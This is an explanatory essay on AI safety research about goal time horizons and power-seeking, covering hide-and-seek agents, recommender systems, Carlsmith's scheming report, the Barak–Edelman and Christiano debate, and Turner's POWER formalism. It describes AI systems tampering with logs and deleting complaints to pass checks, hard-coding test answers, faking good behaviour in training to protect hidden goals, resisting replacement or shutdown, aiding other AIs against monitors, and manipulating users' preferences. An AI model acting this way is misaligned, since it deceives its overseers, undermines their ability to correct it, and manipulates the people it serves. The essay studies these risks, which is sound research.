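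### Control of resources in hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) found in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* that AI agents can learn to take control of resources in a very small world. At OpenAI, they trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes. At each step, the hiders scored 1 if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers scored the opposite. A game lasted 240 steps, but for the first 96 the seekers could not move and nobody scored. Agents could move around, grab objects, and lock them so that the other team could not move them, but they earned no points for these actions.

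At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased. After about 25 million games, the hiders were using the preparation time to build shelters from boxes and lock them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers had learned to climb in with the ramps. Within 10 million more, the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building. Baker and colleagues thought this would be the last stage, but by 380 million games the seekers were climbing from a locked ramp onto a box and riding the box to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking every box they weren't using.

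Carlsmith sees this as a rudimentary case of AI systems discovering that resources are useful. He points out that the hiders had no obvious direct use for the ramps and took them because the seekers could use them.

The agents' time horizon mattered because the hiders earned nothing during the preparation time, so all their building and locking was for later rewards. A hider with a goal that extended only ten steps ahead would have had no reason to touch a ramp until just before the seekers could move, which would probably have been too late. Baker and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.998, so at the start of a game a reward on the last step still counted for about 62 percent of an immediate one.

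In one variant, the seekers scored points by collecting food, and the hiders lost the same number of points. The hiders could not move for the last 60 steps, so they had to arrange their defences in advance. They pushed the immobile seekers into a corner during the preparation time and walled them in with boxes, whereas Baker and colleagues had expected them to build a large fort around the food. The hiders learned to disable their opponents in this way even though their world contained little more than boxes, food and other players.

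The agents also exploited flaws in that world. They could ride on boxes only because the simulation let them push themselves along without touching the ground, and some hiders fled the play area behind a shield of boxes. But an agent could sense only nearby walls and the position, speed and size of objects and other agents, and its actions affected only the simulation. Its score did not depend on who owned the computers or when the experiment would end, so training did not reward it for learning about either.

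The agents' skills did not transfer well even to other tasks in the same simulation. They did better than untrained agents on three of five tests. But in a test that involved building a shelter around a cylinder, they learned slightly more slowly than agents that had never played hide-and-seek, and ended with the same score. OpenAI concluded that the agents could move objects precisely in the game but could not use that skill in other contexts without a lot more training.

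The hide-and-seek experiment is therefore good evidence that training can lead agents to control resources without directly rewarding them for it, but weak evidence about what happens when developers try to prevent this. As Carlsmith notes, the researchers seem to have been testing whether tool use would emerge, and it is unclear how much the agents were planning, if at all.

### Harm without power-seeking

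A narrow system can do serious harm without seeking power. In Carlsmith's electrical grid example, the controller neglected town B during storms but never tried to extend or defend its control. A long time horizon could make that harm worse. Suppose the controller models only demand, weather and equipment condition, and aims to keep town A supplied for twenty years. It might save the best spare parts for town A while town B's lines decay, and town B's residents might not notice for a decade. But it would use only the controls engineers had given it. Carlsmith argues that such harm is easier to limit than harm from a power-seeking system, because the system can do no more than its existing power allows and will not try to keep that power.

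Carlsmith also describes a controller with a broad model that plans strategically to supply only town A but doesn't consider plans that involve seeking power. It could predict what would happen if it broke into other computers, but it never evaluates the idea. Training might produce such a system, since developers will presumably penalise any power-seeking they observe. Carlsmith thinks such a system would be delicate, because it would have to keep overlooking an option that its model could represent and that would serve its goal. He discusses a comparison with people, who rarely consider murder, perhaps because they have learned not to. But murder also rarely serves their goals, and he expects people would consider it more often where it did.

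The longer the controller's time horizon, the more valuable the plans it would have to overlook. With a one-day goal, it loses nothing by never considering how to resist engineers who plan to replace it next month. If its goal gives equal weight to every day of the next ten years, more than 99 percent of what it aims at comes after the replacement. Any training that rewarded success over those years would tend to weaken its habit of ignoring such a valuable plan. A controller whose model doesn't include the engineers doesn't depend on that habit. The two controllers might behave identically for years, but a new way of searching for plans could be enough to make the one that models the engineers dangerous, while the other would first have to learn about people.

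### When the model widens

Systems can learn about people after deployment. Carlsmith notes that a system's capabilities are easier to control if its internal settings stay fixed after training. But developers may want systems that learn on the job and remember earlier events. A system may also infer something strategically important from data that looked harmless. The grid controller's maintenance records, for example, might show that supply to town A falls whenever a certain team of engineers has updated the controller's software.

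A system like MuZero learns to represent whatever helps it predict future rewards. Training gives it a reason to represent shutdowns if they occur and lower its later rewards, but not if they never occur. A longer time horizon makes more of the world relevant to predicting rewards. The power company's board of directors has almost no effect on tomorrow's supply to town A, but over ten years its investment decisions may matter more than the weather. Training for long-term results can therefore widen a narrow model, and some theorems show that reliable success at long-range goals requires an accurate model of the relevant surroundings.

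Tools can widen a model much faster. An engineer might connect the controller to a language model so that it can explain its decisions, and the controller could then consult the language model about anything. Carlsmith describes a company that automates its long-term strategy by combining several limited systems. One generates plans, another predicts their effect on long-term earnings, a third predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides them into tasks. Together they form a strategically aware planner that tries to increase the company's earnings, though none of them has that goal individually. Checking that each system is narrow would therefore not show that the combined system is narrow.

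A wider model matters only if the system's goal applies to what the model now covers. MuZero learned to estimate who is winning a game from the current position, and those estimates do not measure whether it would be bad for a technician to unplug the computer. Even with a model of the technician, it might have no reason to interfere. The grid controller's goal would apply as soon as its model widened, because almost any event can change how many hours town A has electricity over twenty years. Replacing the controller with a fairer one would probably reduce those hours.

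This route could take a narrow system further than the other routes to power, because a model that has grown to include ways of gaining power may also have grown to include the people who would object. But the system might not learn about both at the same time. Suppose the controller has learned that the company usually grants its requests for emergency authority, but not that a regulator reviews those requests every three months. It would make them too often, and the regulator would notice. A long-term goal gives a system reason to be patient about obstacles it can foresee, but not about a regulator missing from its model. So if the model widened gradually, people would probably see clumsy attempts before competent ones. They might get no such warning if the controller gained access to a language model that already contained information about how regulators work.

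### Power gained by trial and error

A system can also learn to gain power without understanding what it is doing. The seekers that rode on boxes did not need to understand the simulator's flaw, because training reinforced any behaviour that raised their scores. Carlsmith quotes an even simpler case, in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast simulated organisms reproduced. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing during it. When Ofria randomised the test conditions, they evolved to use their faster methods only some of the time, so some still got through. The organisms evolved ways past his controls twice, although they had no model of him and no long-term goal.

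Recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos that people see, show how a longer time horizon might change the behaviour of a system with a narrow model. Suppose a recommender gets ten clicks a week from a user by showing what the user already likes. It could instead promote a type of content that is easier to supply, which would get eight clicks a week for the first four weeks and thirteen a week after the user comes to like it. The first approach gets more clicks over four weeks (40 to 32), but the second gets more over twelve (136 to 120). If developers score the recommender over twelve weeks, training will favour changing what the user wants, even if the recommender's model includes only lists of items and clicks.

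In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tested this idea on simulated users whose preferences changed according to a model from earlier research. They compared a recommender trained for long-run engagement with a myopic one that served users' current preferences. Both drove users' preferences towards a single point, but the long-run recommender did so more strongly. Carroll and colleagues then scored each recommender by how far the preferences it produced departed from ones they considered safe, such as the preferences users would develop if they saw random recommendations. The long-run recommender scored 35 percent worse than the myopic one, which scored 40 percent worse than a recommender they had penalised for such departures.

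The researchers' model determined how the simulated users changed, so the experiment shows what long-run training can exploit if real people change in the same way. Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice. The myopic recommender's results also show that a short time horizon is only partial protection. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) makes the theoretical point that over short periods a system could not detect slow changes in users, and so could not learn to cause them. But the system could still cause them by accident. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes a hypothetical recommender that maximises immediate enjoyment, shows ever shorter and more stimulating content, and gradually shortens its users' attention spans. A longer horizon also rewards such changes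 when they increase later engagement.

Influence over what millions of people want is a kind of power, but the recommender can use it only to get more clicks. To gain more power by trial and error, a system needs many attempts and has to survive its failures. In hide-and-seek, agents needed about 132 million games in one standard set-up to learn to lock the ramps away from the seekers, and they could lose any number of games while they learned. A recommender also gets many attempts, because it serves many users at once. A grid controller scored once a year would get only twenty attempts in twenty years. A long time horizon therefore makes power worth having but also makes learning to get it by trial and error much slower.

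Trial and error works best against recurring obstacles, such as users losing interest or a test that Ofria runs on every mutant. It is little use against an obstacle that occurs only once, such as a decision by a company's engineers to shut down a recommender. The recommender would get no second attempt, and nothing it had learned from clicks would help it predict the decision.

### Power that people hand over

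People might also give a narrow system more power because it does its job well. Carlsmith points out that deployment is often a series of decisions, each of which gives a system somewhat more influence. If the controller kept town A's lights on cheaply for five years, the company might give it the neighbouring county, then the reservoirs, and then permission to act without an engineer's approval. Carlsmith expects the pursuit of efficiency to encourage this, since human involvement slows a system down more as it gets faster and more sophisticated. A controller with a long-term goal would be more attractive to the company because it would maintain its equipment and avoid savings that cause failures later.

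The controller would never be seeking power, but its neglect of places like town B could now affect a whole region. It could gain more control this way than by trial and error, perhaps over a national grid, because the people who could stop it would be the ones giving it control. Its hold on that control would be weak, because if the government ordered the company to switch it off, it could neither foresee the order nor prepare for it. Switching it off could still be hard for the company, which might no longer employ anyone who knew how to run the grid by hand.

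Such a narrow model also limits how much people can usefully delegate to the system. Carlsmith notes that specialised systems may respond less flexibly when their surroundings or tasks change, and the hide-and-seek agents' poor results on new tasks are a small example. A controller for a national grid would have to deal with fuel markets, strikes and changes in the law. The company would have good commercial reasons to add these to the controller's model one by one, and once it had added enough of them, the controller could foresee the government's order.

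## Arguments about which combination training and demand will produce

The company in the last example had commercial reasons to widen its grid controller's world model piece by piece. Large language models, by contrast, have a broad world model before anyone gives them a task, so whether one ignores or resists its coming replacement depends mostly on the time horizon of its goals. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about how training and customer demand will affect that horizon.

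### Why breadth usually comes first

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. They first pretrain it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast collection of human writing, then fine-tune it to follow instructions and complete tasks. To predict how a news report about a bank run continues, the model needs some representation of depositors, regulators and panic. The collection also includes court judgments, memoirs of office politics and papers on how AI companies monitor their models. A model fine-tuned to book dental appointments therefore also contains information about bank runs and AI monitoring.

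In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman (2022) estimate that a worker who reads or hears ten pages a day takes in about 2 million tokens a year. They expected future AI systems to train on about a trillion tokens, which would take the worker half a million years (the essay's figure of 5 million is an arithmetic error). They conclude that training will fix many of a system's basic abilities before it starts work. Training will also fix much of the system's world model by then.

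Predicting one token at a time also teaches a network about slow processes, since a history of a company, for example, may cover forty years in a few thousand words. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano pointed out in 2022 that language models already understood a fair amount about how events unfold over long periods, although their training rewarded only predicting the next word. A system can therefore model events decades ahead without having any goals that extend that far. But Christiano also expected that developers could quickly fine-tune such a system to pursue distant outcomes, since it would already have the relevant knowledge.

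Developers could still choose narrower systems. Barak imagined a company that used separate AI systems to propose a software feature, write it, test it and measure the results, each with its own training data and objective. Christiano agreed that developers would probably build many systems that did different things and checked one another's work, but he thought it unrealistic to train them separately and hope they would work well as a team. When another reader asked why a single system should know about code, servers and users, he answered that many tasks require some understanding of all three and are hard to divide cleanly. Language models had been moving towards combining such knowledge for several years. Barak's division of labour would limit each system's goal more than its world model, because a code-testing system built from a pretrained network would still have that network's knowledge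 of other subjects.

### Barak and Edelman's case for short-term systems

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, both computer scientists, expected AI to surpass people in software engineering, hacking, marketing and parts of science. They doubted that it would take control from people, because they thought most of its power would come from systems with short-term goals.

Barak and Edelman attribute a goal to a system if pursuing that goal is the simplest explanation, in hindsight, of what the system did. They call the goal long-term if its horizon is similar to that of taking over the world, which requires planning over a long time and dealing with great complexity and many other agents. Winning a chess game and choosing stocks to maximise next week's return are short-term goals, while maximising a company's market value over the next decade is a long-term goal. The definition combines a goal's time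 horizon with its scope. In practice, the classification also depends on how soon someone can judge the work. A bridge should stand for a century, but they class its design as short-term because engineers can test the design before building it.

They argue that people would lose control to AI only if two hypotheses were both true:

1. There will be a powerful AI with long-term goals.
2. In several key domains, only AI systems with long-term goals will be powerful.

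They accept that someone may build a successful long-term system. But it would have to compete with people who had powerful short-term systems, and they think it would have a decisive advantage only if those systems were much weaker than it was.

Barak and Edelman imagine two companies, one with AI engineers and advisers but a human chief executive, and the other consisting entirely of AI. An AI adviser could simulate the effects of a decision and justify its advice in terms people can check, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share. An AI chief executive would add something only if it found strategies too complicated to justify this way. Barak and Edelman compare such a strategy to a chess program's queen sacrifice, whose only full explanation may be an enormous tree of moves and replies. The company would have to follow the strategy blindly for years before it saw any benefit.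 They find little or no evidence that such strategies work outside games, and think that sensible boards would not trust them.

They also suggested that developers might extract powerful short-term components from a long-term system, as the chess engine Stockfish had borrowed ideas from AlphaZero. Christiano did not think the chess example showed this, and Edelman agreed that extraction would probably be extremely hard. Their case therefore rests mainly on their other claims, that superior skill matters less over long periods and that short-term training tends to produce short-term goals.

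### Whether skill matters less over longer periods

Barak and Edelman's main analogy is weather forecasting. A sophisticated model forecasts the next few days much better than a simple rule does, but its errors grow with time until it does no better than the historical average for the season. They expect the same in economics and politics, where many people react to one another. If so, an AI chief executive with vastly more computing power than a person might make ten-year plans hardly better than a person's.

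AI Impacts describes the kind of plan this argument rules out. An AI confined to a computer says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in their next conversation, starting a chain of events that ends with factories able to kill everyone. Small unpredictable disturbances would derail such a plan, however intelligent the planner. But *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* points out that a general argument from chaos would also show that people cannot plan, which they plainly can. The essay argues that what matters is whether people have already found all the regularities that planners can use.

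Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, objected that Barak and Edelman had misapplied chaos theory. In many chaotic systems with a bounded range of states, small measurement errors grow until the initial measurements are useless for prediction. The weather behaves roughly this way. But Kosoy argued that resources and technology have no upper limit on any relevant scale, and that economic growth has continued for a long time without settling into a fixed pattern. Barak replied that one can separate a predictable trend from the chaotic part. He argued that a fairly simple rule captures the trend best, and that the rest is noise in the long run, which especially affects complicated rules.

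Barak's reply is persuasive about elaborate strategies but does not rule out long-term power-seeking, which can be very simple. Nobody can predict which companies will dominate in twenty years, but whoever has more money and computing power then will probably have more options. Uncertainty strengthens the case for accumulating resources that are useful in many situations. People can follow this rule as easily as an AI can, so it gives an AI no advantage in strategy. An advantage would have to come from carrying out the individual steps, such as writing software or finding security flaws, and Barak and Edelman already expected AI to be better than people at those. To compete, people would need short-term AI systems that did the same work equally well and stayed on their side.

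Barak and Edelman's other evidence comes from tests that the Swedish army gave to recruits. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Members of parliament had scored about 0.7 above, and doctors 1.2. The chief executives earned about three times as much as the doctors, so companies valued something the test did not measure. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent of scorers, around 3 standard deviations above average.

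Christiano thought this was the weakest part of the essay. Leaders also need experience and other abilities that correlate only modestly with test scores, and companies choose them imperfectly. If companies always appointed the most suitable person in a thousand, and the correlation between test scores and suitability were only 0.25, the average chief executive would score about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, as in the Swedish data. But each additional standard deviation on the test would still predict a quarter of a standard deviation more suitability. The Swedish figures also rise with company size, from about 0.4 for companies with 10 to 24 employees to 0.85 for the largest. Edelman accepted that the chief executive argument might be the essay's weakest, but added that a human leader might use short-term AI to make up for any lack of intelligence.

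### From short-term training to long-term goals

Barak and Edelman also argued that long-term goals are hard to train directly. If a system receives a reward only after H steps, and each step has a probability p of leading to a dead end, its chance of reaching the reward is (1 − p)^H. When p is 1 percent, the system gets through 100 steps about 37 percent of the time but 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts. A company cannot replay a year the way a chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move. They therefore expected developers to train powerful systems on short-term objectives. They thought a long-term goal would consistently emerge from such training only if it was correlated with the short-term objective.

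One of their examples is an AI programmer that earns a reward whenever its code passes a set of tests. In deployment, it also writes the tests for its future work. It could write one faulty test, accept a low score now, and get high scores on every later task. Barak and Edelman think this worry is unfounded because training rewarded each task separately. They point to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could have made its whole output more predictable by repeating a nonsense word but did not. The first few repetitions would have been very unlikely, but after about ten, each new one would have been almost certain. The example shows that short-term training need not produce a long-term version of the same objective, but GPT-3 did little that could be called pursuing a goal.

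Christiano agreed that AI would probably have its greatest advantage in short, well-defined decisions. But he thought Barak and Edelman had considered only one reason why every powerful system might have long-term goals, namely that developers wanted long-range planning and trained for it. He described two other reasons that don't require a system to be especially good at long-range planning.

**Longer feedback to prevent tampering.** Suppose a business trains an AI to write software. It could judge the code by reading it, but it would learn more by running it and seeing what users say in the first hour. Training on first-hour results also rewards code that fakes the logs or deletes complaints. The business might discover this weeks later, when it contacts users directly or notices that they have stopped coming back. It would naturally label these cases as failures and train the AI on them.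 The AI might then learn not to tamper, or it might learn to tamper only in ways that people won't discover later. If it learns to avoid later discovery, its goal now extends weeks past the task, even though the business only wanted help with short tasks. Each later discovery that the business trains on could extend the goal further.

The same thing could happen without retraining if developers discard systems that misbehave. Suppose 95 of 100 candidate systems have short-term goals and tamper whenever they can, while 5 have long-term goals and wait. If a late check exposes 90 percent of the tamperers, systems with long-term goals make up about a third of those that remain. After a second check like this, they make up 84 percent. Christiano's rough guess was a 40 percent chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the methods of 2022.

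Edelman objected that the tampering would hurt businesses themselves, so they would have a strong reason to deal with it properly, as they do with dishonest employees or false accounts. Christiano agreed that it would probably hurt their profits. But when a problem is common enough to affect profits, a business can often make it disappear quickly by fine-tuning, and that response might teach the AI to avoid discovery. Barak suggested keeping deployment separate from training, so that a system has no stake in how its code performs in use. This would stop late discoveries from lengthening the time horizon of its goal, but the business would lose some of the best evidence about whether the code works.

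**Good behaviour for the sake of a later goal.** A system that acquires a long-term goal during training has reason to score well, because a low score might lead training to change the goal. Almost any long-term goal would give it this reason. Christiano could think of very few short-term goals that would lead to equally good scores, the obvious one being the score itself. Training on short tasks could therefore produce long-term goals that have nothing to do with those tasks. He estimated a chance of about 25 percent that this becomes a serious problem, soon enough to matter and too hard to solve with simple fixes.

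Edelman found this plausible but speculative. He argued that a system with a suitable short-term goal can improve gradually over many episodes, while one with an unrelated long-term goal has to work out within each episode how to score well. He also argued that training would have to produce long-term goals almost every time for long-term systems to be the only powerful ones. Christiano thought occasional failures would be much less dangerous but still a problem, since developers might not be able to tell which systems were affected. People would also rely on AI systems to guard against other AI systems, and some of these might help the system they were supposed to stop.

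### Carlsmith's two sources of beyond-episode goals

Carlsmith's *Two sources of beyond-episode goals*, part of his 2023 report on scheming, examines in more detail Christiano's concern that a system might behave well to serve later ends. A beyond-episode goal concerns outcomes later than any that the training score directly rewards. Carlsmith thinks a system might acquire such a goal by accident, or training might create one because having it makes the system score better.

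His example of an accident is a system rewarded for collecting gold coins. It might learn to want as many coins as possible in the current episode, or as many as possible over all time. Both goals produce the same behaviour as long as the system can't give up coins now for more later. If a system with the second goal later learns that it is in training, it may conclude that the best way to collect coins over all time is to behave well until training ends. A system might also acquire a long-term goal after it understands its situation. For example, an AI scientist might gradually develop a desire to understand as much of the universe as it can.

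Carlsmith expects such accidents mainly because goals don't come with deadlines by default. A system given five minutes to solve a mathematics problem may still have the goal of solving it when the time is up. Ngo and colleagues similarly expect goals to broaden as a system generalises beyond its fine-tuning, much as some people who want approval come to want it from later generations too.

Training also works against beyond-episode goals. If the mathematics system spent its five minutes writing an appeal for someone to solve the problem within the next century, it would get a low score. Developers can also test for such goals by offering the coin collector more coins later if it gives up some now, and penalising it for accepting. Carlsmith warns that this works reliably only before the system knows it is in training, because afterwards it might refuse the offer in order to protect its long-term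 goal.

Pretraining makes this warning more serious, because long-term goals can be harder to remove when a broad world model comes first. A gold-collecting program that starts with no knowledge may have a goal long before it learns that it is in training. A language model has already learned about AI training before it starts its first task. Developers may therefore have little or no time to find and remove a long-term goal before the system can recognise the test, though a model that knows about training may not yet use that knowledge to choose its actions.

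Carlsmith also considers a system that starts with several conflicting impulses and later reflects on what it really wants. Some people come to care about the distant future in this way. He does not treat this as strong evidence about AI, since many reflective people still choose short-term goals. He also worries that alignment researchers who care about the very long term may assume that every rational mind would too.

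Training might also create a long-term goal because the goal improves the system's score. Suppose an AI scientist wants to satisfy its curiosity during the current episode, and this sometimes distracts it from its work. Training could correct this by making the system care about the work. But training could also extend the curiosity over years, so that the system works hard now to be free to explore later. Unlike an accidental goal, this one would exist because it led the system to cooperate with training.

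Training changes a network in tiny steps, each of which usually has to improve the score. Giving a system's curiosity a slightly longer time horizon might not help, because the system would still have no hope of avoiding changes to its goal within that time. Carlsmith compares this to turning someone who wants to spend time with their family into someone devoted to the far future by slightly adjusting the connections in their brain. He doesn't rule it out, because intuitions about what small steps can achieve are unreliable, as they were about whether eyes could evolve. Training could also gradually strengthen a weak long-term motive if one had already appeared by accident and was producing good behaviour.

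### Why short-term score-seeking may win

Mallen gives a reason to expect the opposite result in his January 2026 essay for Redwood Research. A system that pursues a high score for its own sake needs only that goal, while a system with a long-term goal also needs a way to decide whether a high score still serves it. In training a high score always does, so the system never uses its plan for when it doesn't. Mallen suggests that this unused machinery might degrade or never develop, leaving a simple score-seeking system.

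This is a reasonable answer to Christiano's point that many different long-term goals lead to good scores. The number of such goals matters less if each one requires extra machinery that training does not reward. But nobody knows how much extra machinery a long-term goal requires, and it may be very little if the system already has a general ability to reason about the future.

Score-seeking systems could also have long time horizons, depending on whose score they pursue. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (Woodruff and Mallen, March 2026) considers a system that wants high rewards for every copy of itself, including future ones. Human writing usually refers to an AI model by a single name, as though all its copies were one individual, and developers often train a model to have a consistent character. A system might therefore begin reinforcement learning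 with a concept of itself that covers many episodes, and through that concept pretraining would directly affect the time horizon of its goals.

Woodruff and Mallen, by contrast, expect reinforcement learning to discourage systems from caring about reward outside the current episode when episodes affect one another. For example, a model might cheat on a task and then, in a separately scored episode, have to report honestly how it did the task. A system that cares about future rewards might hide the cheating so that developers don't prevent it next time, but it would then get a low score for the report. Similarly, when several copies work on the same software and each is scored on its own part, a copy that neglects its part to help the others loses reward. This pressure may be absent if developers train copies in complete isolation.

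A system that wanted future rewards could learn to behave selfishly in training to protect that goal. But wanting current rewards and wanting future ones are so similar that training might more easily change the goal than teach the system to hide it. For near-future AI systems that seek reward, Woodruff and Mallen tentatively give a 55 percent chance that they care only about the current episode, a 25 percent chance that they care about later episodes and protect that goal, and a 20 percent chance that they care about later episodes but do not protect it. Together, the last two figures give a 45 percent chance that systems that want only reward care about more than the current episode. Woodruff and Mallen base these estimates mostly on argument, and they say that several of the underlying questions need experiments.

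### Long-term work from short-term systems

Customers will want long-term results, whatever training tends to produce. A company wants profits over many years, and a government wants a pension system that stays solvent. In *Two concepts of an episode*, another part of his 2023 report, Carlsmith describes a company that rewards an AI immediately for actions that seem likely to increase the company's long-term profit. The AI might learn to seek the immediate reward. But if the company judges the actions well enough, the best way for the AI to get high rewards may be to care about long-term profit for its own sake. Training on short episodes would then give the AI a long-term goal because the company wanted one.

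Barak thought businesses could avoid this by breaking long-term plans into steps with measurable results. A company's leaders might aim for profits in ten years, while an AI engineer only had to make the website faster. This works well when people know which short-term measures matter, but less well for something like a pension system, where a change might look successful for twenty years before it fails.

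The chained forecasts described in Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* could supply some of the missing long-range predictions. In the essay's example, a model makes excellent forecasts up to a month ahead. Asked in August about a November election, it gives a polished but poor answer, because in training it was always rewarded long before such questions were settled and so learned to impress whoever was scoring it at the time. Developers could instead ask it in August to predict the answer it will give in September, when it will be asked to predict its own October forecast of the election. They would score the August answer in September, the September answer in October, and the October answer after the election.

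Suppose the developers penalise the squared difference between each forecast and the next. The model's best forecast is then the average of its possible next forecasts, weighted by the probability it assigns to each. If it assigns equal probabilities to giving a candidate a 70 percent or a 40 percent chance in October, its best forecast in September is 55 percent. This is also its honest estimate of the candidate's chance of winning, provided that the October forecast will be honest. The October forecast is honest because the election result determines its score, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier forecast.

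The idea resembles temporal difference learning, an established training method in which a system uses its next estimate to correct its present one. In the election example the discount factor is 1, so the final result keeps its full influence on the August forecast even though each forecast is rewarded within a month. A reader of the essay *Higher-order forecasts* had suggested a similar chain for human forecasters, who have little incentive to predict events in 2050 if they won't learn until then whether they were right.

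Small, consistent biases can add up over a long chain of forecasts. If each weekly forecast is a tenth of a percentage point too optimistic, and the model expects the next one to be as well, the error could reach 52 points over ten years. Redwood Research notes that every link produces an error that training can correct. But a tenth of a point would be hard to distinguish from a week's ordinary surprises, so the correction might take a lot of data.

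The chain also needs a trustworthy final result. If the model predicts that hostile AI systems will control the scoring by then, it may give whatever answers they would reward. Forecasts can themselves change the events they predict. In an example from Redwood Research, several AI companies ask the model whether their competitors will develop AI cautiously. The model predicts a race, each company speeds up in response, and the prediction comes true.

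Recursive forecasting works much better for giving advice than for directing action, because an AI trained to improve the forecasts might learn to tamper with the measurements that decide the final result. The method could therefore help provide the AI adviser that Barak and Edelman wanted, at least for questions with a clear answer, but it does much less to show that a system with short-term goals could safely replace a chief executive.

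### The 2022 predictions in 2026

Barak and Edelman expected AI to surpass people in software engineering and other technical fields over the next few decades. Progress has been much faster than they expected. METR estimated, mostly from software tasks, that Claude Opus 4.6 has a task-length horizon of about 12 hours, which fits their prediction that AI engineers would be extremely useful. Software counts as short-term work in their sense because someone can test it as soon as it is finished.

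Their doubts about reinforcement learning have held up less well. In 2022 they wrote that it had achieved very little outside games and other simple settings, but by 2026 developers were routinely using it to train language models on tasks with checkable answers. Their formula helps to explain why. A system with a 1 percent chance of hitting a dead end at each step almost never completes 1,000 steps, but one with a 0.01 percent chance completes them about 90 percent of the time. Pretraining gives a system enough knowledge to avoid many dead ends, and an agent that can notice and correct its mistakes can recover from some of the others with only a delay. Dead ends still limit these systems, but now on much longer tasks.

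In 2022, a reader asked Barak whether he was predicting that AI systems in 2026 would be unable to work mostly on their own for long periods in varied settings, and offered to bet on it. Barak replied that he expected them to work in small steps that people could understand, as a self-driving car might cross the United States by driving from one point to the next. He did not expect developers to train the car by sending it out repeatedly and rewarding it only if it reached Los Angeles. The long software tasks support the reader's optimism about autonomy, at least in that field, but they don't refute Barak, since programmers' work also consists largely of small steps that others can check.

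These tasks also don't show that AI systems have acquired long-term goals. An agent can do 12 hours' worth of human work to pass a test at the end. In May 2026, Mallen wrote for Redwood Research that current AI systems often write answers to particular tests directly into their code, train on the questions meant to test them, or play down problems in their work. This behavior looks more like the short-term tampering that Christiano described than patient pursuit of a distant goal, though a patient system would try not to leave such evidence.

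Training on longer tasks may still lengthen the time horizons of future systems' goals. It extends the period over which a system is rewarded for planning ahead, from a single token in pretraining to hours or days. Carlsmith has a hazy intuition, which he admits he cannot justify, that a system trained to care about the next month or year is more likely to start caring about the indefinite future than one trained to care about the next five minutes. If he is right, demand for better AI engineers could lengthen these horizons even if nobody wants an AI chief executive.

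Barak and Edelman's prediction about chief executives will take longer to test. If a company had adopted an AI's ten-year strategy on the day their essay appeared, the strategy would still have about six years left.

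## Mathematical results on time horizon and the value of power

A ten-year strategy is worth following only if its later gains make up for its early losses, which depends on how much weight a system gives to later years. In simple artificial worlds, researchers can calculate this exactly. Their results show how the time horizon of a goal changes which positions give an agent power. In most of this work, the agent is assumed to have a complete and accurate model of its world, so the time horizon varies while the model stays as broad as possible.

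### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T, a reward function R and a discount factor γ. At each step the agent is in some state s, receives the reward R(s) and chooses an action a. T(s, a) gives the probability of each possible next state. In Pac-Man, for example, a state is everything on the screen, and the actions are the directions the player can move. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

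A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Its value is the expected sum of the discounted rewards it collects. An optimal policy has the highest possible value, written V\*(s, γ) for an agent that starts in state s. To follow such a policy, the agent has to know T perfectly and work out the best course of action, however complicated. No real system can do this outside very small problems.

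### Turner's definition of power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from the idea that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They treat each possible reward function as a goal and ask how well an agent in a given state could do, on average, across many of them:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

E is the average over reward functions drawn from a probability distribution. For each one, V\*(s, γ) is the most discounted reward the agent could collect from state s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next. The remaining rewards come at least one step later, so each includes a factor of γ, which dividing by γ removes. Multiplying by 1 − γ turns the total into an average per step, since a steady reward of 1 adds up to 1/(1 − γ). Without this multiplication, POWER would usually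 grow without limit as γ approached 1.

Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward. If it can choose between two states and stay in the one with the higher reward, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers. With nine states to choose from, its POWER is 9/10.

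Which states have the most POWER depends on the distribution of goals. If every goal in the distribution were for the agent to be switched off, the off state would have the most. Turner and colleagues therefore prove results that hold for most ways of assigning the same set of rewards to states. Suppose an agent can switch off permanently or enter a hallway that leads to two rooms, where it can stay. The off state and the two rooms have rewards of 5, 3 and 1 in some order. In four of the six orders, the 5 is in one of the rooms, so an agent that cares mainly about the long run prefers the hallway. In general, if one action gives the agent a copy of every option another action gives, plus some extra ones, at least half of the rearrangements of the rewards favour the action with more options.

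### How the discount factor changes the value of a position

Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), analyzes POWER when γ is close to 0 and when it is close to 1. When γ is close to 0, only the next step matters. If actions have deterministic results and rewards are independent random numbers, the state with the largest number of immediate successors has the most POWER, wherever those successors lead. When γ is close to 1, temporary rewards hardly matter, and POWER depends on the states, or repeating cycles of states, where the agent could remain indefinitely. A state that gives access to more of these usually has more POWER, even if they take a long time to reach.

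One of the thesis's diagrams shows the ranking of two actions reversing. An agent in state 1 can stay there, go up to state 2 or go down to state 3. Going down gives it more POWER when γ is near 0, and going up gives it more when γ is near 1. This would happen, for example, if state 3 opened onto three rooms that all led to the same dead end, while state 2 opened onto a single corridor that led to three rooms where the agent could stay. With random rewards between 0 and 1, the two states would have

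POWER(state 2) = ½(1 − γ) + ¾γ

POWER(state 3) = ¾(1 − γ) + ½γ

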